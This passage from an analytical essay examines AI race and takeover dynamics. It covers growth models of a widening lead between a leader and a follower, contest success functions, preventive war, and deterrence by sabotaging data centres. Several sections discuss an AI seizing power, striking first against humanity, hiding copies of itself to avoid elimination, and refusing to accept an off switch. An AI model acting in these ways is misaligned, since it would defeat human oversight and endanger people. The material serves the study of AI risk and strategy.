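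Sytsma presents the ranges as a way to explore what could happen and describes the results as patterns within the model rather than forecasts. The runs are good evidence that a lead could become decisive in more than one way. But the share of runs that end in an outcome can't be treated as that outcome's probability, because nobody has evidence that all values in the ranges are equally likely.

### What the follower can still do

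Sytsma also tests whether the follower could act after falling well behind. He takes the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, goes back to the point when the leader first became five times as rich as the follower, and changes the parameters from then on.

The policy he calls full-stack denial is meant to slow the leader's research and restrict its access to computing power. The medium version reduces β and μ by 20 percent, increases τ by 40 percent, and lowers λ₁ by 0.04 and λ₃ by 0.02. Ecosystem containment is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and purchasing rules. Its medium version reduces ρ by 20 percent and β by 10 percent, and lowers λ₂ by 0.02.

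| Policy | 100-fold gaps averted with self-reinforcing technology | Averted without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When medium denial fails to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delays the gap by an average of about 11 months if the technology is self-reinforcing and almost five years if it isn't.

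Denial does badly against self-reinforcing technology largely because Sytsma assumes it lowers λ₁ by only 0.04. Since the positive values of λ₁ are spread evenly up to 0.5, this makes only 8 percent of them negative, which is close to the 6 percent of gaps that denial averts. A treaty or an attack that greatly slowed the leader's research might do much better, but the simulation doesn't include one.

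The higher success rates also need some care, because a gap counts as averted if it stays below 100-fold until year 20, even if it is still growing. If the follower applies medium denial in the flywheel example, the lead keeps widening, but the log gap takes about 13 years to double instead of four and a half. Going from a fivefold to a 100-fold gap then takes about 19 years instead of seven, and the extra 12 years could be extremely valuable to the follower.

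Sytsma concludes that early action matters more than forceful action. If strong denial starts early enough, it averts about a quarter of the extreme gaps, even with self-reinforcing technology. But in his equations, a policy strong enough to shrink the lead would work just as well at a tenfold gap as at a twofold one. Early action helps mainly because the leader then has further to go to reach the 100-fold line before year 20. The log gap has to grow 6.6 times from a twofold gap, but only double from a tenfold one.

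The real advantage of acting early could be larger than this. In Sytsma's model, the follower can impose the same policy at no cost however poor it has become, and the leader doesn't retaliate. In practice, a bloc with a tenth of its rival's income would probably have less influence over suppliers and other countries. If it never controlled any of the chips or machines that the leader needs, even early denial would be hard to carry out.

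### If catch-up changes with the gap

Sytsma keeps every feedback and catch-up parameter constant for 20 years, apart from the policy changes. If λ₁ is 0.5, the top of his range, and the leader's technology starts 2.7 times as good as the follower's, the ratio between them has more than 9,500 digits after 20 years. Something would have to slow the divergence long before then.

Catch-up might stop the gap from growing if it became stronger as the gap widened, since a follower further behind has more to copy. Suppose λ₁ starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.05 per unit of the technology gap, with no other feedback. The gap stops growing at 2, when the leader's technology is 7.4 times as good. If λ₁ falls by only 0.02 per unit, the gap stops growing at 5, when the leader's technology is 148 times as good. Sytsma acknowledges in a note that this kind of catch-up would make fewer leads widen and would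 turn runaway divergence into a large but finite gap. A sevenfold gap would leave the follower in a very different position from a 148-fold one, and the model gives no reason to expect either.

*Agreements Have a Clock* gives an example in which the gap between leader and follower settles at a constant size. It measures capability on a scale from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. Each month, the follower makes progress through its own research and also closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap by copying the leader. If the leader's monthly progress exceeds the progress from the follower's own research by a steady 0.02, the gap settles at 0.02/0.106, or about 0.19.

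This follower closes half the gap in six and a half months through copying alone, while the fastest technology catch-up in Sytsma's range takes 2.3 years. If technology spread that quickly in his flywheel example, the lead would shrink once hardware became scarce. However, the monthly rate comes from a scenario rather than a measurement. In that scenario, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

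Catch-up can also weaken as the gap grows. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2005) compares two accounts of how productivity spreads between countries. In the first, any country that is behind can catch up, while in the second, a country with too little human capital can fall further behind because it can't use what others have discovered. Data from 1960 to 1995 fit the second account better. A follower that lost its best engineers and could no longer afford chips might be in the same position, even if it could read every paper the leader published.

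Self-reinforcement could also weaken as research gets harder. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) divides the strength of AI's feedback on research by the rate at which further progress becomes more difficult. Improvements build on one another while this ratio is above 1. If the feedback is constant and research becomes harder without bound as AI approaches the limit of current methods, the ratio must eventually fall below 1. In one of his example curves, with a feedback strength of 4, the ratio starts at 2 and reaches 1 halfway to that limit. A new method could move the limit and start the process again. Keeping λ₁ positive for 20 years would probably require several such breakthroughs, most of them made by the leader.

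Burtsev's extension to several developers also shows why an intelligence explosion can occur without a positive λ₁. Suppose two laboratories are equally good at using each other's improvements, and each has a score of 0.6 from its own work and another 0.6 from its rival's. Neither could sustain the feedback alone, but the two scores add up to 1.2, so progress speeds up for both. The gap between them shrinks because each improvement helps both equally. Sytsma labels every run with a positive λ₁ as an intelligence explosion, but λ₁ measures whether the leader's advantage reinforces itself after the follower has copied what it can.

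The follower in his model can also never overtake the leader, since every link between the gaps favours the leader. AI companies have often overtaken one another, and a breakthrough could put the follower ahead before the feedback had made the gap very large.

Even a clearly widening gap may not be the kind Sytsma has in mind, because a gap can widen without the lead feeding on itself. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, models a case without such feedback, in which poor countries automate their economies in the same way as rich ones but 10 years later. After 25 years in its main scenario, poor countries still have about a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay, because rich countries' growth accelerates first. The gap stops widening if growth then stays high and steady, and closes if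 the boost from AI fades.

By then, a follower that started level with the leader would be at the fivefold gap where Sytsma's follower begins to act. It couldn't tell from income alone whether it faced a temporary delay or a permanent loss. Sytsma advises watching the feedback itself, including how quickly the leader expands its use of AI, how much it invests in hardware, and how much its AI improves through use.

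## How large a lead takeover requires, and whether a rival would wait

Growth models, including Sytsma's, give the ratio of the AI's power to its rival's at each date. The AI takes over only if that ratio is large enough for it to win. The ratio it needs depends on how strength translates into victory and on whether the rival waits while the ratio grows.

### From a power ratio to a chance of winning

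Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, which take the strength of each side and give each side's chance of winning. *Economics of Conflict* (2006) compares them to production functions, which turn inputs such as labour into output. The traditional version uses the ratio between the two sides:

leader's chance of winning = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

*A* is the leader's power, *B* is the follower's, and *m* measures how strongly an advantage in power affects the chance of winning. Sides with equal power have even chances whatever *m* is. A tenfold lead gives the leader a 91 percent chance if *m* is 1 and a 99 percent chance if *m* is 2. The table shows the lead needed for a given chance of winning, and how many times the leader's power must double within its lead time to produce that lead.

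| *m* | Power ratio for a 90% chance | Power ratio for a 99% chance | Doublings for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 | 9,801 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 99 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

If *m* is 1, the leader's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined power, so it follows the same S-shaped curve. If *m* is 2, the chance rises from 50 to 99 percent in half the time, which is 23 years instead of 46 at a growth-rate gap of 0.1 a year.

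Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the *Situational Awareness* essays, thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive" after a rapid intelligence explosion (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). For a six-month lead to give a 99 percent chance of victory, the leader's power would have to double about every four weeks if *m* is 1, but only about every eight weeks if *m* is 2. The lead required depends as much on *m* as on the speed of growth, and nobody knows what *m* would be in a conflict between AIs.

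Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between the two sides:

leader's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(A − B)))

The constant *k* sets how much each extra unit of power counts. With a *k* of 0.04, a leader with ten times its rival's power wins 59 percent of the time if they have 10 units and 1, and 97 percent of the time if they have 100 and 10.

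Whether a constant ratio is safe for the follower can depend on which form is used. Suppose the leader has 14 units, the follower has 10, and both double four times. The ratio form with an *m* of 1 gives the leader a 58 percent chance throughout. The difference form gives it 54 percent at first and 93 percent at the end, when it is 64 units ahead. If growth is slower than exponential, like the distance between Kokotajlo's two cars, the leader's chance can fall under the ratio form while it rises under the difference form. But *k* might fall as both sides grow. If it is inversely proportional to their combined power, the difference form also depends only on the ratio.

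Hirshleifer thinks the ratio form suits a battle on open ground, with full information and weapons that stay fully effective. The difference form suits conflicts in which the loser can hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. An AI with hidden copies of itself would be hard to eliminate, as would a country with submarines at sea. He also cites a study of battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which extra strength helped most when the sides were nearly equal. The difference form matches this finding, but in the ratio form with an *m* of 2, extra strength helps a side most when it is 58 percent as strong as its opponent.

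The difference form also allows one side to give up without a fight. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits about 66 units of effort and gets 93 percent of the prize, while the second commits nothing and gets 7 percent. A follower with little at stake might accept that, but a country that expected to lose its independence would probably value the prize at least as much as its rival did.

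### Why one number may not be enough

These formulas still treat power as a single number, and Kokotajlo argues that world output is a poor choice for that number. He thinks people could lose control to AI before economic growth speeds up. New technology takes years to spread through an economy, while an AI that wants control only has to neutralise its opponents. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not accelerate much until around 1850. Small Spanish forces had conquered the Aztec and Inca empires long before that, with help from local allies and epidemics.

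Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first, because AI products could spread much faster than earlier inventions. The conquests also depended on advantages that output doesn't measure, so they show that a takeover could happen at a power ratio that looks harmless when measured in output, but not how large an advantage an AI would need.

A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* replies that one can at least put an upper bound on the share of world output an AI would need for takeover. An AI that controlled more than half could probably win by direct military force, even without a special talent for persuasion or sabotage, and any cleverer route would require a smaller share.

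This bound is useful but less secure than it sounds. If *m* is 1, half of world output gives only an even chance of victory, and a 99 percent chance requires 99 percent of output. Just over half would be enough if the larger side always won, as in Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat. Hirshleifer treats this case as the limit of the ratio form when *m* is infinite.

Nuclear weapons weaken the bound further. Suppose a leader has a 98 percent chance of destroying each of its rival's 100 warheads, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying them all is then only 13 percent. It would need a 99.9 percent chance per warhead to raise that to 90 percent. A leader with nine tenths of world output might not achieve this, while one with a much smaller share might achieve it if its lead were in finding submarines or intercepting missiles.

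Experts disagree about whether AI could remove this obstacle. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025), a collection of papers, considers whether human-level AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive abilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others worry that AI could locate missile launchers or build a defence that stops every incoming missile.

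A leader can also have a decisive advantage without using it, because, as Kokotajlo points out, it might be too cautious or too ethical to try. Suppose the leader is ten times as strong as its rival but can't tell whether *m* is 0.5 or 2. Its chance of winning is 76 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second, or 87.5 percent on average. If it wants to be 90 percent sure, it has to wait until it is about 17 times as strong. Several AIs could each go through a period when they could win but aren't confident enough to try.

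### Why a rising side cannot buy peace

A leader can wait for a larger lead only if its rival waits too. The rival's position gets worse every year, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why the two sides might not be able to avoid a war, even if they agree about who is stronger.

The obstacle to a deal is the lack of trust that Fearon described. The rising side can break any agreement once it is stronger, so the declining side has little reason to believe promises of a generous share later. If the rising side can't hand over enough immediately, the declining side attacks.

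A two-period version makes the condition exact. In each period, the two sides divide something worth 1. The later period stands for the whole future and counts *w* times as much as the first. A war in the first period would decide the division in both. The declining side would win that war with probability *p*, and fighting would reduce its payoff by *c*. If it waits, its probability of winning falls by Δ.

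value of fighting now = p(1 + w) − c

most it can get by waiting = 1 + w(p − Δ)

The 1 in the second line is the whole of the present prize, which is the most the rising side can give up today. In the later period, the rising side will concede only what the declining side could expect from a war. Fighting is better if the first line is larger than the second, which simplifies to

w·Δ > 1 − p + c

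Suppose the two sides are equally strong, so that *p* is 0.5, and the cost of war is 0.2. The right side of the inequality is then 0.7. If the future counts only as much as the present, the declining side never attacks, because it can't lose more than 0.5. If the future counts ten times as much, it attacks to prevent any loss greater than 7 percentage points.

Powell's own rule has the same structure but treats the cost of war differently. War destroys a fraction *f* of everything, including all future benefits, and the declining side keeps whatever a later peace saves. In the notation used here, it attacks if

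w·[Δ(1 − f) − f] > 1 − p(1 − f)

If war destroys nothing, both rules reduce to w·Δ > 1 − p. If war is destructive, a side that cares enough about the future will still fight over any loss of power in the two-period version. In Powell's version, the loss must also be larger than f/(1 − f), which is about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of everything and 25 points if it destroys a fifth. Under this rule, two equal sides would never fight if war destroyed more than a third, because neither could lose more than 50 points by waiting. An all-out nuclear war would probably destroy more than that, so a rational rival would fight only if it believed it could keep the war limited.

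The size of Δ depends on growth. In the next table, the two sides start equal, *m* is 1, and war costs 0.2. The leader outgrows its rival for one year, after which the balance stays fixed. If every later year counts as much as the present one, *w* is the number of later years the rival cares about.

| Growth-rate gap | Leader's chance of winning after a year | Later years that must matter for the rival to attack now |
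|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 52.5% | 28 |
| 1 a year | 73% | 3 |
| 8.3 a year | 99.98% | 1.4 |

The leader gains at the rival's expense, so the faster growth that makes a lead worth having also gives the rival more reason to attack before it is too late.

That reason weakens once the rival has fallen behind. If war does the same damage in each case, an equally strong rival that expects to lose everything attacks if the future counts more than 1.4 times as much as the present. That threshold rises to 3 for a rival whose chance of winning has dropped to 30 percent, and to 11 at 10 percent. The danger of preventive war is therefore greatest early, when the leader might still look far from a takeover.

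In a slow shift, by contrast, the rival can keep postponing its decision. At a gap of 0.1 a year, its chance of winning never falls by more than about 2.5 percentage points in a year, far below Powell's 11-point limit for a war that destroys a tenth of everything. Powell describes a related model by Fearon in which one side makes a long series of demands, each just small enough that the other prefers to accept it. The rival could give way like this until it had little left, because war would not look worthwhile in any single year.

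What counts as slow depends on how quickly the two sides can revise their terms, because a period in the model is the time between rounds of bargaining. Governments often take years to negotiate a treaty. If AI capability doubled every month, the balance of power could change completely before they next revised their terms.

A first-strike advantage can have the same effect as a shift in power, because a side that waits gives its opponent the chance to attack first. In Powell's model, if war destroys a tenth of everything, no peaceful division is stable when attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by 6 percentage points and being attacked first lowers it by the same amount. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons.

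### When the declining side is humanity

Goldstein treats humanity as the declining side in a war with AIs and gives three reasons to expect its chance of victory to fall. AIs improve as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they may help improve themselves. He considers sudden jumps especially dangerous because Fearon's work suggests that rational sides can adjust peacefully to gradual change. The AIs might also foresee a human attack and strike first.

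People and AIs would bargain over some things that are themselves sources of power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and people become weaker if they allow it to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either issue. He compares them to the Golan Heights in 1967, where whichever side held the high ground would have had a large military advantage.

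The two sides might also disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. A war could also be harder to limit. Human enemies sometimes agree to spare cities, civilians or prisoners because both sides have them, but an AI may have none to protect.

A commenter on Goldstein's summary of the paper objects that the argument assumes people can negotiate with the AI, whereas a superintelligence might be more like a hurricane than a hostile state. Goldstein partly agrees, since he limits his argument to AIs with roughly human levels of power and says it does not apply when one side is overwhelmingly stronger.

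Faster growth also leaves less time to make a deal. If bargaining makes sense while AIs have between 10 and 90 percent of all power, then by the growth curve that limited period would last 44 years at a growth-rate gap of 0.1 a year, but only about six months if AI power doubles monthly and human power stands still.

Powell's problem arises only if the rising side can't bind its future self. AIs might escape it if they could make binding commitments, perhaps with the verification tools that DiGiovanni describes. But people would also need to be able to check those commitments, and they have a poor record of understanding what goes on inside AI systems.

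### When the declining side is another country

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. Supporters of a race assume that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, China has good reason to attack the American project before it succeeds.

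They think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, if it could hide its progress, or if its rivals thought they were likely enough to win the race themselves. Rivals who didn't understand would not be racing, so there would be no reason to race against them. A project of this size is unlikely to stay secret because it uses so much energy, equipment and staff. Rivals who expect to win must be close behind, which leaves the United States no time for safety work. Racing also gains the leader little if rivals can steal its work, and if they can't, they have more reason to use force.

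Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage requires a very rapid leap in military capability. If the leader pulled away gradually, its rivals would have time to copy its technology or interfere. Powell's model complicates this, because rivals that fall behind gradually also have less reason to interfere at any particular moment and might never feel that they had to.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other shows restraint too. In their example, each country gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice unless a country is at least 89 percent sure that the other will race.

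This argument's main weakness is its assumption that racing alone is worth so little. If it were worth 12 instead of 2, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did, and they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* considers how the United States and China could end up in one. A government that was confident of controlling its AI and surviving its rival's response would value racing alone at the higher number. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons to doubt that confidence, but a government deciding whether to race would act on its own estimate.

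### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival might be able to stop the leader without a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will sabotage any project that threatens to give one country control over the others. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and attack data centres physically if those failed. A leader that expected sabotage would not try to race ahead.

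Hendrycks and his co-authors consider this the default because AI projects are hard to protect. Data centres above ground can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building them underground could take three to five times as long. They also want countries to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

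Some research on war supports the basic logic. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises his work with Alexandre Debs, which finds that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment. In their model, peace always prevails if a rival can see the investment clearly, because the investing country knows that going ahead would bring an attack, so it holds back. War can occur only if the rival is uncertain about what the country is doing.

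AI is hard to measure, which is a serious problem for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues point out that it is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that deterrence requires clear limits that rivals can monitor, and a credible ability and willingness to enforce them. It is unclear whether anyone could meet these conditions for AI. Most sabotage between countries has also happened in wartime, so destroying a data centre in peacetime would be a dramatic escalation.

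Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that the threat of sabotage works only if the important decision-makers on both sides already believe in it. A leader who doesn't may continue racing, and then treat the sabotage as an unprovoked attack. They also expect such a standoff to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier to build. They acknowledge that an unrestrained race would also risk escalation.

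A rival should accept a greater risk of war if sabotage would prevent the shift in power than if it would only delay it. Suppose the rival expects its chance of winning to fall by 20 percentage points, and values winning at 1 unit per year for the next ten years. Preventing the loss is then worth 2 units. If sabotage has a 60 percent chance of success and the rival would lose 5 units in a war, it should accept up to a 24 percent risk of war. If success would delay the leader by only one year, the rival should accept no more than a 2.4 percent risk, and it would face the same decision again the next year.

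*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats. This avoids the risks of sabotage, but it brings back Powell's problem, since the leader has to convince its rivals that it will still restrain itself when nobody can force it to.

### Whether a leader could promise restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. A country usually does this by arranging to lose something, such as money or reputation, if it breaks its word. But a loss that seems large today might be trivial to a country with a decisive advantage. Its leaders might also change, or become more ambitious as dominance came within reach.

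They suggest some measures that might last longer, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how AI systems behave. More speculatively, a country could set up mechanisms that make it very difficult to use its advantage against others. They don't think any of this could fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it.

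Real rivals will be less certain, so the promise may not have to be perfect. A rival might doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy its opponents. Suppose a rival gives each of these a 60 percent chance, given the ones before it, and would lose 50 percentage points if all three were true. The chance of all three is 22 percent, so its expected loss is about 11 points. If the future counts ten times as much as the present and the right side of the two-period rule is 0.7, the rival attacks. If the United States can halve the rival's estimate of the third chance, the expected loss falls to about 5 points and the rival waits.

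Patell and Guest note that experts differ widely on how likely a preventive attack is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the low end. Even so, Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. These beliefs also make a lead seem worth racing for.

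The newsletter Import AI concludes from this that, although governments need to understand what powerful AI could do, the better they understand it, the more reason they may see to attack a rival that is building it. Keeping them uninformed is hardly realistic, since the leading companies now publish both their forecasts and data on how fast their models are improving.
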